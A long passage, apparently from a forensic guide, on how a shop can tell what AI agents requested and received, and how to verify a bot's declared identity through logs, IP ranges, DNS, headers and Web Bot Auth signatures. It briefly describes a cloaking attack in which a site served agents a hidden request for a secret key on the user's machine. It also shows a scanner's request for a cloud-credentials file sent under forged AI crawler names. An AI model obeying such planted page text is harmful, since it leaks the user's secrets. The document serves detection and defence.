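| 11 | GET /kettles/model-b | dynamic | 200 | 11,655 | 200, 47,390 bytes |
| 12 | GET /delivery, only if changed | dynamic | 304 | 0 | 304, no content |
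| 13 | HEAD /kettles/model-c | dynamic | 200 | 0 | 200, no content |
| 14 | GET /account/orders | dynamic | 403 | 4,512 | No line |

The CDN handled 14 requests. It answered nine from stored copies (the list of kettles and eight page components), blocked one and forwarded four. During this visit the shop delivered three of the documents the agent asked for, which were the list and the pages for kettles A and B. The agent's browser probably already had the delivery terms from an earlier visit.

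An investigator with only the origin log has four lines, three of them with status 200. Anyone who copied just the addresses and status codes into a spreadsheet would conclude that the agent received pages about three kettles, because the spreadsheet omits the fact that the request for kettle C was a HEAD. The origin log also lacks the requests for the list of kettles and for the images and scripts. Without the images and scripts, a full browser looks like a simple text fetcher, which would misdirect the search for its owner. The most serious omission may be the request for the customer's orders, because without it the investigator would wrongly conclude that the agent never tried to open the account.

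The CDN log can instead lead the investigator to overcount. It has 12 lines with a 200, and four remain after removing the page components, again because of the HEAD request for kettle C. The cache status is "dynamic" on five lines, which Cloudflare defines as not eligible for the cache, adding that the firewall may have blocked the request. An investigator who assumed that the origin had answered all five requests might suspect that someone had deleted a line if the shop produced an origin log with only four. The field for the origin's status would be zero on line 14, showing that the origin did not answer that request.

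The same 304 in the origin log can also occur when the agent received the full page. Suppose instead that the CDN has its own stored copy of the delivery terms, and that copy has expired. When the agent requests the page, the CDN checks with the origin whether the copy is still good. The origin replies with a 304, and the CDN sends the agent the full page with a 200. Cloudflare describes such responses as revalidated and advises customers to leave them out when adding up the bytes their origin served. Only the CDN's log line shows whether the agent was sent the full page.

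The origin log can also contain requests that are missing from the CDN's log, because a client that knows the origin server's address may connect to it directly.

### Pages that scripts build

Everything so far assumes that each page is a separate document, but many shops send a short, nearly empty document with a script that requests the product data and builds the page in the browser. When a visitor moves from kettle A to kettle B, the script may fetch data from an address such as /api/products/b and change the address bar to /kettles/model-b. The server never receives a request for /kettles/model-b, so searching the log for that address would find nothing, even though the agent received the whole product description.

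The investigator therefore needs the shop's developers to explain which data requests belonged to which pages on the date of the visit. Even that is sometimes not enough. If the script puts the product number in the body of a POST request to one shared address, every kettle produces the same kind of log line, because ordinary access logs omit request bodies. If the script sends messages over a single open connection, an hour of browsing may produce only one log line.

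A client that runs no scripts receives the complete but nearly empty document, with a 200 status, and none of the kettle's details. Of the nine coding agents that Borysenko tested, only Aider and OpenCode fetched the page with a full browser running without a window, so they were the best equipped for sites like this. A 200 for the document with no data requests after it suggests that the shop never sent the product details.

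An agent's choices on the page also affect which log lines follow. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), which compares AI-driven and conventional crawlers on live websites, found that most differences between crawler set-ups appear only after the home page. It also measured how agents' clicks on cookie banners change the scripts that load. The same agent could leave different traces on two visits to the shop if it accepted cookies on only one, so a missing advertising script doesn't show that the page failed to load.

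### Why analytics miss many visits

Shop owners often look for an agent in their analytics dashboard because it is easier to read than a log. Many analytics products, including one from Cloudflare, depend on a beacon, a small script that runs in the visitor's browser and reports the page view. A beacon's report is evidence that the page was rendered, because a program must normally run the page's code to send it. The evidence is not conclusive, because anyone who knows the address that receives these reports can send a false one.

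A client that doesn't run scripts never triggers the analytics beacon. *Which Bots Show Up in Your Analytics?* (findutils, November 2026) tested this with ten kinds of automated visitor, each of which opened a test page three times. Five were simple download programs, four of which sent user-agent strings that OpenAI and Perplexity publish for their bots. The five programs made 15 requests, which all appeared in the server log but not in the analytics. The other five visitors used Chrome in various ways and all triggered the beacon, and two of them looked like a person.

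This informal test covered a single page on the tester's own machine, with three visits per client. It does not show how the real OpenAI and Perplexity bots behave, because the tester only used their names. Still, a larger test would be unlikely to change the difference between download programs and browsers, because it follows from how beacons work.

Newswire's *What AI bots did on a New Zealand news site* (2026) reports 12,396 requests from AI bots in 11 days and says that most of this traffic is invisible in Google Analytics. The site counted the requests with a plugin that recognises known bots. The plugin would miss a local agent that sends Chrome's user-agent string, and Google Analytics might count that agent as a human reader, so adding the two figures would not give the site's total AI traffic.

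Some analytics products also receive a beacon's report but leave it out of their dashboards. SealMetrics' *Test Visits Not Appearing (Filtered as Bot Traffic)* explains that the company's system accepts reports from automated browsers but excludes them from customers' statistics. An empty dashboard therefore doesn't prove that no script ran. More elaborate page scripts also record mouse movements and typing, which are useful mainly for telling agents from people.

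### Different content at the same address

Even when the site delivers the whole page, the address alone doesn't establish what the agent received. The price of kettle A may depend on the date, the country or whether the customer has logged in. Some sites give agents a different page altogether.

Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents* describes one legitimate way for an agent to receive a different version of a page from the one the origin sent. If a site has switched the feature on, a client can ask for a page in Markdown, a plain-text format that language models handle easily. Cloudflare fetches the ordinary page from the origin, converts it and removes the header, footer, navigation and scripts. Suppose the shop prints its returns policy only in the footer. The origin log would record delivery of the full page, but an agent that asked for Markdown would not have received the policy. Cloudflare's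 log has a field for the content type of the response, which should distinguish the two versions if the shop collected it. Mohanadasan's *Cloudflare Markdown for Agents. I Tracked Every AI Request for 44 Days* reports 1,421 requests for Markdown on one site.

With this feature, the client requests the other version. Some site owners instead detect AI user-agent strings and serve those agents separate pages, a practice that Google's John Mueller has criticised, according to Search Engine Journal. The agent then has no indication that a person would have received a different page.

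A hostile site can use the same method to attack an agent. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a site that served people ordinary documentation but served agents a page with a request for a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack worked on the coding agent Cursor with all three models tested. The experiment was small, but it shows why a user can't check what the agent received by opening the same address later. In a real attack, the attacker might hold the only record of the malicious page.

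The best remedy is to keep each response, or a hash of it together with an archived copy of each version of the page. Logging a version number with every request takes less storage. Fetching the page again later is a poor substitute. *Get In, Decide, Prove* mentions an open-source tool that fetches a shop's pages under several AI user-agent strings and compares each result with a browser's. This can reveal that the shop treats declared agents differently today, but it can't recover last month's page. A shop that sorts visitors by IP address could also pass the test while serving agents different content.

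### Content that reaches an agent without a visit

An agent can accurately describe a kettle sold on a shop's website without sending the site a request. It may have read the product page in a search engine's index, a web archive or a copy its provider stored earlier. Even better logging by the shop would not record this, because the agent read the page elsewhere.

Seiden and colleagues measured how common it is among AI chatbots. They set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visitor its own version of the facts. One visitor might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. The researchers treated each combination of user-agent string and network as a separate visitor, and recorded which details, called canary tokens, each received. Two months later they asked 22 chatbots about the sites and looked for the tokens in the answers.

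The researchers got usable answers from 18 chatbots. Eight repeated details that the sites had given to another company's search crawler, such as Google's or Brave's. They then took some of the sites offline, and a week later seven of the eight chatbots still returned such details. A site's log for the day of a user's question might therefore contain nothing relevant, and the visit that supplied the answer might appear weeks earlier under Google's crawler. The study covered chatbots' search features, so it doesn't show how often this happens with agents that operate a browser.

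Canary tokens also give a site rare evidence of what reached the model. If the shop put a different harmless code in every copy of kettle A's page and the agent's answer contained one of them, the model almost certainly received text from that copy. The code must be hard to match by chance. In the study, the smallest pool of possible tokens had 4,761 values and the average site had 592 distinct visitors. A chatbot that invented a value at random from that pool would have about a 12% chance (592 ÷ 4,761) of matching some visitor's token. Two invented values would both match the same visitor only about once in 38,000 tries (592 ÷ 4,761²). The researchers therefore ignored matches on a single token.

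A code's absence from the agent's answer proves much less than its presence. The agent's software may have cut the page short, or the model may have read the code and had no reason to repeat it. The shop also needs the agent's answer before it can look for a code.

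## Checking the identity an agent declares

The log may show that some program received kettle A's page, but the shop still has to find out whose program it was. Anyone can copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's user-agent string by changing one setting in a download program, so the word "ClaudeBot" in a log doesn't prove that the request came from Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs browsers on its servers for customers, advises websites not to identify those browsers by user-agent string, because customers can change it and any other client can send the same one.

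### The names that companies publish

AI companies send several kinds of automated visitor and usually give each kind its own name. A training crawler collects pages that may be used to train future models. A search crawler builds the index for a search feature. A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page when a user asks a question. The table lists these names as of late 2026, and its last column covers agents that operate a browser.

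| Company | Training crawler | Search crawler | User-triggered fetcher | Agent that operates a browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | No documented name; the cloud browser signs its requests |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Claude-Agent, for browsers that Anthropic hosts |
| Google | No separate name | Googlebot | Several, including Google-NotebookLM | Google-Agent, for agents that Google hosts |
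| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | None listed; Comet looks like ordinary Chrome |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document most of these names themselves, and Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists Perplexity's two.

User-agent names change, so an investigator needs the ones in use on the date of the visit. Anthropic used Claude-Web and Anthropic-AI before ClaudeBot, according to Search Engine Journal. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026) reported in late March that Google would introduce Google-Agent over the following weeks, so its absence from a February log is not evidence that Google's agent didn't visit. Dated copies of the documentation help establish which names were in use, such as Search Engine World's copy of OpenAI's list, updated on 2 November 2026.

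One site owner noticed Claude-Agent in November. In *Duet is a polite agent*, Loosemore (2026) describes trying a preview of Duet, Anthropic's forthcoming personal agent, and learning that its browser adds "claude-agent" to the user-agent string. But when Loosemore asked Duet about bin collections, it got the data through a connector, which links directly to the service without opening its web pages. Searching the site's page requests for "claude-agent" could therefore have missed that access.

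Bot management products give agents their own names. According to OpenAI, Cloudflare's product uses both "chatgpt-agent" and "ChatGPT Operator" for OpenAI's cloud browser. Searching the raw user-agent field for these names would probably find nothing, because the browser sent an ordinary Chrome string when Willison tested it.

### Why the type of visitor matters

A genuine ChatGPT-User request for kettle A's page points to a user's action in ChatGPT or a custom version of it, but a genuine GPTBot request doesn't show that a ChatGPT user wanted a kettle. OpenAI's OAI-AdsBot visits only pages that someone has submitted as advertisements on ChatGPT, so its requests suggest an advertiser rather than a shopper.

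Most AI traffic that sites can recognise is crawling. TechRadar reports Fastly's estimate that crawlers make 85% of AI requests, and Emmons found in late 2025 that ClaudeBot accounted for nearly all of Anthropic's traffic on Akamai's network. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, ranks 15 types of bot that together make up 99.9% of bot traffic, and agents that operate a browser are not among them. These counts include only visitors that the counting software recognises, so they can't establish how rare such agents are.

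A crawler's type is a less reliable guide to how a company later uses a page. OpenAI states that when a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may use a single crawl for both purposes. A page that GPTBot collected could then contribute to a ChatGPT search answer even if the log has no entry for OAI-SearchBot.

### Comparing the address with the published ranges

An IP address is much harder to fake than a user-agent string. The server sends its replies to that address, so a client that faked its address would not receive them and could not complete the connection. Before relying on the address, the investigator has to confirm that it belongs to the visitor and not to a CDN or another proxy.

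The next step is to check whether the request's IP address is in the list that the operator publishes for the agent named in the log. These lists usually give address ranges in a short notation. GreyNoise, a security firm that tracks internet scanning, gives ClaudeBot's range as 216.73.216.0/22. An IPv4 address has 32 binary digits, and "/22" means that the first 22 are fixed. The other ten can vary, so the range contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 addresses, from 216.73.216.0 to 216.73.219.255. A request logged as ClaudeBot from 216.73.220.40 would fall outside it.

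OpenAI publishes a separate IP address list for each of its named bots, so a request declared as ChatGPT-User has to be checked against the ChatGPT-User list. But TrustMyIP found several ranges in the lists for both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, because the two crawlers share infrastructure. An address in one of those ranges is evidence that OpenAI sent the request, but only the user-agent string indicates which crawler it was.

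The comparison also has to use the list as it stood on the day of the visit. An operator may have added or dropped a range since then, so checking a June request against a list downloaded in December can wrongly confirm or reject the declared identity. A site that expects disputes can save each list daily and hash it along with its logs. Otherwise the investigator has to find a web archive copy from about the right date, and there may not be one.

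### Reverse and forward DNS

A reverse lookup in the domain name system (DNS) finds the name associated with an IP address. Willison used one to check a visitor calling itself YandexBot. The lookup of 213.180.203.138 returned a name ending in spider.yandex.com, which Willison took as confirmation.

A reverse lookup alone can't confirm an agent's identity, because whoever controls a block of addresses decides what names those addresses return. An impostor with its own block could make every address in it return a name ending in yandex.com. A forward lookup of the returned name can detect this. Only someone who controls yandex.com can make that name point to 213.180.203.138, so if the forward lookup returns that original address, the impostor didn't fake the name.

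The investigator should check the whole hostname pattern, not just a familiar ending. Google documents two patterns for its user-triggered fetchers, one ending in gae.googleusercontent.com and the other in google.com. But hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, traced forged AI crawlers to machines rented from Google Cloud, whose hostnames also end in googleusercontent.com. An investigator who checked only that ending could mistake a Google customer for Google.

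DNS lookups return current records, and a rented cloud address can pass to a new customer within hours. Lookups are therefore best done on the day of the visit, with the result and time saved beside the log. If an operator hasn't set up reverse names for its agents, a lookup can't confirm their identity, and the investigator has to rely on the operator's published IP ranges.

### Comparing the other headers

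A program that copies ClaudeBot's name may not copy the rest of its request. GreyNoise published partial fingerprints of the HTTP headers from Anthropic's real crawler and from an impostor. The real crawler sent eight headers and no language preference, while the impostor sent five and specified US English. Because an impostor could eventually copy the headers, GreyNoise advises sites to trust the name only when both the fingerprint and the IP address match the real crawler's.

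This check can also reject a genuine agent. In Willison's test, the ChatGPT agent's user-agent string named a Mac and another header named Linux, yet the request was genuine. Such a mismatch shows that at least one header is inaccurate, which can happen when a company runs a browser on Linux servers and gives it a common user-agent string.

An agent's requests can also help check its identity, if the investigator compares them with those of the type of agent it claims to be. In GreyNoise's data, Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt more often than any other path, at 12% of its traffic. Crawlers keep a copy of that file, so the absence of requests for it is informative over several days but not over one visit. This is a poor test for user-triggered fetchers, because OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, and Google says its own user-triggered fetchers generally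 ignore them.

### What a match or a mismatch supports

If the address was on the operator's list on the date of the request, the request very probably came from the operator's systems. Anthropic confirms that an address on its list indicates one of its own crawlers. The match does not identify the user behind a fetcher or agent, and several users' agents may share one address.

Google's user-triggered fetchers include features on customers' own sites, such as one on Google Cloud that lets readers retrieve a news feed. A request from an IP address on a general fetcher list might therefore come from one of those sites rather than an agent. Google-Agent has a separate list, and a match there is much better evidence that an agent on Google's infrastructure made the visit.

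If a request's IP address is not in the operator's published ranges, the visitor may be an impostor. But the investigator may also have an outdated list, the server may have logged a proxy's address, or the operator may have started using a range before publishing it. A single mismatch is therefore enough to call the request unverified, but calling it forged takes further evidence, such as a request for a password file or a dozen different bot names from one address.

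A company's stated rules can't establish whether a request came from its bot when the dispute is about whether the company follows those rules. Anthropic states that its bots obey robots.txt, so a ClaudeBot request for a forbidden page might seem to come from an impostor, but that conclusion assumes Anthropic keeps its promise. The address check avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the visitor behaved.

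### How common impersonation is

Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise found impostors using six AI crawler names that belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Requests under all six names came from the same 824 IP addresses, with the same HTTP fingerprint, and were looking for passwords and cloud keys. GreyNoise checked every address against the four companies' ranges and found no match. The forged ClaudeBot string was identical to Anthropic's, so no filter based on the string could have distinguished the forged requests from real ones. Blocking a network would also have achieved little, because the addresses were spread over 795 blocks of 256.

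Site owners put the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI training. *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Google introduced the name in September 2023 and that no Google crawler sends it as a user-agent string. Any session that declares it can therefore be identified as forged without an address check, and GreyNoise counted 263,849 such sessions.

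GreyNoise found almost equal volumes for the six names, so there may also have been about 260,000 forged ClaudeBot sessions. It counted only thousands of sessions under that name from Anthropic's real addresses, so the great majority of ClaudeBot sessions on its sensors were probably forged. The proportion is likely to be lower on an ordinary shop's site, which has pages for real crawlers to collect.

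Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports a larger total of more than six million requests for private files from clients posing as AI crawlers. Some requests were for .env files, which often hold an application's passwords and keys, and others were for data left behind by Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code. The total counts requests, so it doesn't show how many attackers there were or how many sites lost data.

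A single script can add a lot to such a total. hrbrmstr ran decoy servers that offered fake Amazon cloud keys, and in late August and early September 2026 recorded visits from a handful of Google Cloud machines. Each run of the script used between 43 and 473 forged user-agent strings, mixing AI crawlers with ordinary browsers. Twice, whoever took a key tried it about ten seconds later. hrbrmstr could not tell whether one person or several were responsible.

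Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) found that only about 1% of bot requests in January 2026 came from a verifiable source. The other 99% included requests from ordinary programs that never named an AI company, such as clients that fetch data through a site's API, so the figure does not measure how many requests came from impostors.

Fastly and GreyNoise both sell bot defences and benefit when customers worry about impostors. But GreyNoise published the 824 addresses and the lists it compared them with, so others can repeat the comparison. This makes its finding stronger evidence than a total alone would be, though its sensors aren't a representative sample of websites.

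### Blaming the wrong company, or missing its agent

Fastly gives the example of a site that finds a badly behaved bot using the name ChatGPT and concludes that it has a "ChatGPT problem". If the shop made this mistake, it might complain to OpenAI and block the name. Real customers' requests through ChatGPT would then fail, while the impostor could return a minute later as Googlebot. Bot labels don't necessarily prevent this mistake. In GreyNoise's own data, almost every forged session had the same "Web Crawler" label as real crawler traffic.

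Finding no AI names in a log does not show that no agent visited. CHEQ, another seller of bot defences, points out that local agents are especially easy to miss because they use the customer's own IP address, cookies and login session. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a browser inside Claude's desktop app. This browser is separate from the user's existing tabs and logins, but its requests would normally still come from the user's own IP address, which is not on any Anthropic list.

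Looking up the owner of an IP address can also fail to identify a cloud agent. Arcjet examined a request from ChatGPT's agent and found that its IP address belonged to Cloudflare. An investigator who searched only for addresses registered to OpenAI would have missed a genuine OpenAI agent. The signature in the request's headers did identify the agent, which is the purpose of Web Bot Auth.

Undeclared automation may well exceed the declared kind. Akamai, which sells defences against "evasive scrapers" (programs that collect content while avoiding detection), estimates that they generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots, though not all of them are AI agents. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare detected one of seven browsing agents. Both findings are reasons to be careful with any count based on declared names.

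### One log line worked through

The table below shows one line from a real access log that nxdomain.no published. Three dots replace the web address at the end of the user-agent string.

| Part of the line | Content |
|---|---|
| Client's address | 136.110.92.90 |
| Time | 11:03:21 on 4 September 2026, in a time zone two hours ahead of UTC |
| Method | GET |
| File requested | `/@fs/home/ec2-user/.aws/credentials?raw??` |
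| Status code | 404 |
| Size of the response | 157 bytes |
| Referrer | None |
| User-agent string | `Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; ChatGPT-User/1.0; ...)` |

Taken at face value, the log line shows a ChatGPT user requesting a file of Amazon cloud keys. The declared name belongs to a user-triggered fetcher, so the investigator cannot infer anything from the lack of a robots.txt request.

The string is close to OpenAI's documented version, but that version has "AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko)" before the word "compatible". A difference like this is weak evidence by itself, since companies revise their strings. But in the same second, the address also sent requests with two other versions of the ChatGPT-User string, one with Chrome 131 on a Mac and the other with Chrome 85 on Linux.

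The neighbouring log lines cast more doubt on the declared identity. Within the same second, requests from that address also carried the names GPTBot, GrokBot, Applebot, Perplexity-User and Google-Extended. Nine seconds earlier, the declared browser was Firefox on Ubuntu Linux. Unrelated visitors can share an address, but that would not explain Google-Extended, a name no genuine crawler uses.

The requested path fits the same explanation. It begins with "/@fs/" and ends with "?raw??", as in a known attack on Vite, a tool for building websites. Rijo lists this attack among the activity GreyNoise recorded. The site answered with a 404 and 157 bytes, so it returned a short error page and not the keys.

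The investigator can conclude that a scanner looking for cloud keys almost certainly sent this request under a false name, and that the request failed. The log line doesn't identify who ran the scanner. For a formal report, the investigator should still compare 136.110.92.90 with OpenAI's ChatGPT-User list for 4 September 2026 and record both DNS lookups. If the address were on the list, the investigator would have to explain why OpenAI's fetcher also identified itself as Applebot.

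## Verifying a cryptographically signed request

The scanner in the last example could use ChatGPT's name because anyone can type it. A digital signature is much harder to forge. The signer generates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. A signing program uses the private key and a text to produce a signature, which is a short string of characters. A checking program then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the text. Changing even one character of the text breaks the match, and nobody has found a practical way to produce a matching signature without the private key. The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so an agent operator can safely give it to every website.

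Web Bot Auth applies this method to web requests. It builds on RFC 9421, a February 2024 standard for signing parts of an HTTP message. RFC 9421 does not specify which parts a client should sign or how a website should find the public key. Meunier and Major specify both for bots in their draft, last updated on 1 September 2026.

### How an agent signs a request

The agent adds three headers to the request. Signature-Agent gives the web address where the signer publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers (its "components"), along with parameters such as the time. Signature contains the signature itself.

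Some components are ordinary headers. Others have names that begin with @ and stand for facts about the request, such as @authority for the host name, @method for the method and @path for the page's path. The signature must cover the Signature-Agent header and either the host name or the full web address. Other components are optional.

The draft requires four parameters:

- `created` is the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970.
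- `expires` is the time after which websites should stop accepting the signature.
- `keyid` is a hash of the public key, which tells the website which of the signer's keys to use.
- `tag` is always "web-bot-auth" and separates these signatures from other uses of RFC 9421.

The agent builds the text it will sign by writing one line for each component, in the order of the list, and a last line with the list and the parameters. It sends the signature but not this text, so the website rebuilds the text from the request it received. The check fails if the rebuilt text differs at all from the text the agent signed.

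The website finds the public key in the signer's key directory, normally a file at the fixed path /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory on the signer's own site. The draft also lets signers keep their keys at other addresses. A key at another address is weaker evidence of who the signer is, because some sites let customers or users publish files, while the fixed path is reserved for the domain's operator.

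### A signed request from ChatGPT's agent

The request that Willison logged in August 2025 had all three headers. Signature-Agent named chatgpt.com, and Signature-Input listed four components: the host name, the method, the path and the Signature-Agent header. The signed text should therefore have been:

```
"@authority": simonwillison.net
"@method": GET
"@path": /test-url-context
"signature-agent": "..."
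"@signature-params": ("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent");created=1754340838;keyid="otMqcjr17mGyruktGvJU8oojQTSMHlVm7uO-lrcqbdg";expires=1754344438;nonce="...";tag="web-bot-auth";alg="ed25519"
```

Three dots stand in for chatgpt.com's web address in the fourth line and for the nonce, a long random string, in the last line. The final parameter gives the signature method, Ed25519. The headers Willison printed don't include the request's method or path, so the path here is the one he told the agent to visit, and the method is GET, which browsers use to open a page.

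The `created` value is 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025, and `expires` is 3,600 seconds later, at 21:53:58. Heroku's timestamp for the request's arrival is about two seconds after the signing time, as one would expect of a fresh request.

The signature doesn't cover the user-agent string, the cookie or the IP address, so it is no evidence that the browser was Chrome on a Mac, as listed in the user-agent string. Someone who obtained the headers could also attach a different cookie, and the signature would still match. That would be a serious gap for the kettle shop, which uses the cookie to link a request to a customer's account.

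### The website's checks

A website, or a CDN acting for it, checks a signature in five steps.

1. Read the three headers and find the signature with the "web-bot-auth" tag.
2. Confirm that the signature covers the Signature-Agent header and the host name or full address.
3. Fetch the key directory from the address in Signature-Agent, or use a recent stored copy, and find the key that matches `keyid`.
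4. Rebuild the signed text from the request and test the signature against it.
5. Confirm that the request arrived between the `created` and `expires` times.

In the third step, the website has to take the key from the directory that the request names. Suppose a shop stores every key it has fetched in one list and looks them up by `keyid` alone. An impostor could first send a request that names its own site and is signed with its own key, which the shop would fetch and store. It could then sign a second request with the same key but name chatgpt.com. The shop would find the key, the signature would match, and it would log the request as OpenAI's. OpenAI couldn't prevent this by changing its keys, because the shop would never have looked at OpenAI's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to look up the address and the key as a pair.

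Verifying a signed request can have three results. The request is "verified" if everything matches, "invalid" if a check fails, and "unverified" if the website can't reach either result, for example because the key directory was offline. An "unverified" result is not evidence that the request came from an impostor, since a directory outage may leave every request that depends on that directory unverified.

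A genuine signature can still be reported as "invalid". The ticket seller SeatGeek, which wrote its own code to check signatures from ChatGPT's agent, lists several programming mistakes that cause this, including adding a second pair of quotation marks around the Signature-Agent value and assuming that the components always come in the same order. SeatGeek found its errors by running real requests through Cloudflare's code and comparing the text it rebuilt with the text rebuilt by SeatGeek's own code. A proxy can also break a signature by rewriting the host name or path before the check.

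A genuine request can also fail the check because versions of the draft differ. The current draft requires a label before the address in Signature-Agent. OpenAI's documentation still gives the older form, a bare address in quotation marks, and Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* states that Cloudflare rejects the newer form. An agent that follows the current draft would therefore fail Cloudflare's check. Anyone who finds a failed check in Cloudflare's records should look at the raw header before suspecting a forgery.

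### A signature over the host name alone

A signature is evidence only for the components it covers, and the draft requires it to cover only a few. If the kettle shop receives a request whose signature covers just the host name and the Signature-Agent header, the same signature would be equally valid on a request for kettle A, kettle B or a customer's order history. The signature is good evidence that the agent contacted the shop, but it doesn't show which page the agent requested.

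| Covered component | What it ties the signature to | What someone could still change |
|---|---|---|
| @authority | The shop's host name | The method, page and body |
| @method | GET, HEAD or another method | The page and body |
| @path | The page's path | Anything after a question mark in the address |
| @query | The part after the question mark | The path, unless the signature also covers it |
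| @target-uri | The full address, including the query | The method and body |
| Content-Digest header | The body of the request, through a hash | The method and page |

A signature over @path leaves out the query string, which matters for many shops. If a shop's product pages have addresses such as /product?id=a and /product?id=b, the signature covers only "/product" and can't show which product the agent requested. Signing the full address fixes this, but the signature would then fail to verify if a CDN reordered the query.

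None of the components that start with @ covers the request's body, where a browser puts the contents of a form. The security company Castle published a signed POST request that OpenAI's agent sent to one of its test pages on 1 August 2025. The signature covered the same four components as in Willison's request. It covered nothing in the body, so Castle's description of such signatures as tied to the request's content is too broad. Castle's sample code replaces the real body with an empty one, which doesn't affect the check. If a request signed this way placed an order, the signature would support the claim that the agent submitted the order form, but not a claim about what it ordered.

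A signature on a request can't cover the response, because the response doesn't exist yet when the agent signs. Evidence of the status code, the byte count and the page sent still comes from the shop's own records.

### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at the named address signed the covered parts of the request. Those parts include the `created` time, but the signer sets that time and could enter any value. The shop can check it against its own clock.

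An investigator identifies the signer of a request by the address where the signer's public key is published. Anyone can register a domain that resembles OpenAI's, publish a key there and send requests with valid signatures. The investigator therefore has to read the exact address and find out independently who controls it. For chatgpt.com this is easy, because OpenAI gives the address of the key directory in its documentation.

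A valid signature doesn't identify the user or the run, because different users' agents normally sign with the same OpenAI key. It also doesn't show why the agent requested the page. An agent could add a header that states its purpose and sign that too, but the signature would only prove that the signer made the statement.

### Replayed requests

Anyone who obtains a signed request can send it again, and the copy will pass the same check until the signature expires. The headers pass through the CDN and every proxy behind it, and they may end up in log files that many employees can read. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare also recommends short lifetimes and notes that a minute is often enough for the request to arrive.

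The covered components limit what a thief can do with a copied signature. A signature over the host name alone would let the thief request any page on that site until the signature expired. The signature Willison logged would only let the thief request the same page again. Willison later published all the headers, but the signature was valid for one hour and the post describes a crawler visit 77 minutes after the signing time, so the signature had almost certainly expired before anyone could read the post.

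A nonce is a random value that the signer uses only once. A website that stores the nonces it has received can reject a second request with the same one, though a large site has to share the list among all its servers. Without such a list, the nonce doesn't help the site block a repeated request when it arrives. Meunier and Major told agents to include a nonce in their August 2026 version, but the September version adds no such rule of its own.

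If the logs include the nonce, an investigator can search them for repeats. Two log lines with the same nonce mean that someone replayed the request, the agent reused a signature, or a failed connection led to a second attempt. A replay is more likely if the second line has an unrelated IP address. Without a nonce, a repeated signature is weaker evidence of a replay. Ed25519 always produces the same signature from the same key and text, so two genuine requests for the same page in the same second would have identical signatures.

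Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, wrote to a standards mailing list that the signing mechanism "may be insufficient" for its purpose. Patton and a colleague, Jonathan Hoyland, proposed adding a component that would tie a signature to one encrypted connection, so that a copy sent over another connection would fail verification.

### Stolen and replaced keys

Someone who steals the private key can sign new requests for any page on any site, and websites could not distinguish those requests from the operator's own. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a key immediately, so the operator can only remove it from the directory, and websites keep accepting it until they next refresh their stored copy. The sample directory in the draft lets websites keep that copy for one day (86,400 seconds), so requests signed with a stolen key could pass verification for up to a day after the key is removed.

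Theft of a signing key also affects old evidence, because the thief chooses the `created` time. A key stolen in October can produce a signature dated June. If a log line with a June signature first appears in December, its value as evidence depends partly on whether the key stayed secret until then. If an outsider had received a hash of the log in June, that would remove the doubt.

Operators routinely replace keys. They publish the new key beside the old one, start using it and later remove the old one. Because Web Bot Auth identifies a signer by its address, a changed `keyid` between two visits doesn't suggest a different agent. Grouping log lines by `keyid` would split one operator's traffic into two groups.

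### Platforms that sign for their customers

The company that signs a request may not be the one whose agent made it. Lee's *The age of agents* describes browsing platforms that run remote browsers for their customers and sign the requests themselves. Cloudflare's first group of signed agents, announced in August 2025, included two such platforms, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, as well as ChatGPT's agent and Block's open-source agent, Goose. A valid Browserbase signature is evidence that the request came from Browserbase's service, but the agent behind it could belong to any customer whose requests are signed with the same key.

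Separate keys can narrow down who sent a signed request. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which inspects web pages, runs on the company's browser service, Browser Rendering. Lee explains that URL Scanner has its own signature, so a website can tell it from the service's other users. Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, has keys for individual customers, which Cloudflare has worked on registering in bulk. Such a key would point to the customer's company, though Cloudflare notes that the method doesn't identify individual users.

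A request can also have two signatures. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds a second signature that also covers the first. The website can then confirm that both key holders signed and that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. The second signature doesn't prove that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it.

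### Checking a signature months later

A saved signature stays checkable for years, but only if the site kept everything that went into the signed text. An investigator needs:

- all three signature headers, complete and unaltered
- the method, host name, path and query as the agent sent them, before any proxy rewrote them
- any other header that the signature covers
- the time the request arrived
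- the public key as the operator published it on that date

In one of the two published OpenAI requests, Castle replaced the nonce with three dots. The nonce is part of the signed text, so nobody can check the signature from the published version. A logging system that truncates long headers would cause the same problem.

Willison printed the nonce and signature in full but not the public key. The key's directory entry gave an end date of 8 August 2025, four days after the request, and an operator should remove expired keys. Someone checking the signature a year later might therefore not find the key at chatgpt.com. However, Castle had published a copy of the directory that includes a key with the same identifier as the one in Willison's request. Together, the two posts appear to contain everything needed to check the signature, provided the method and path were as shown above.

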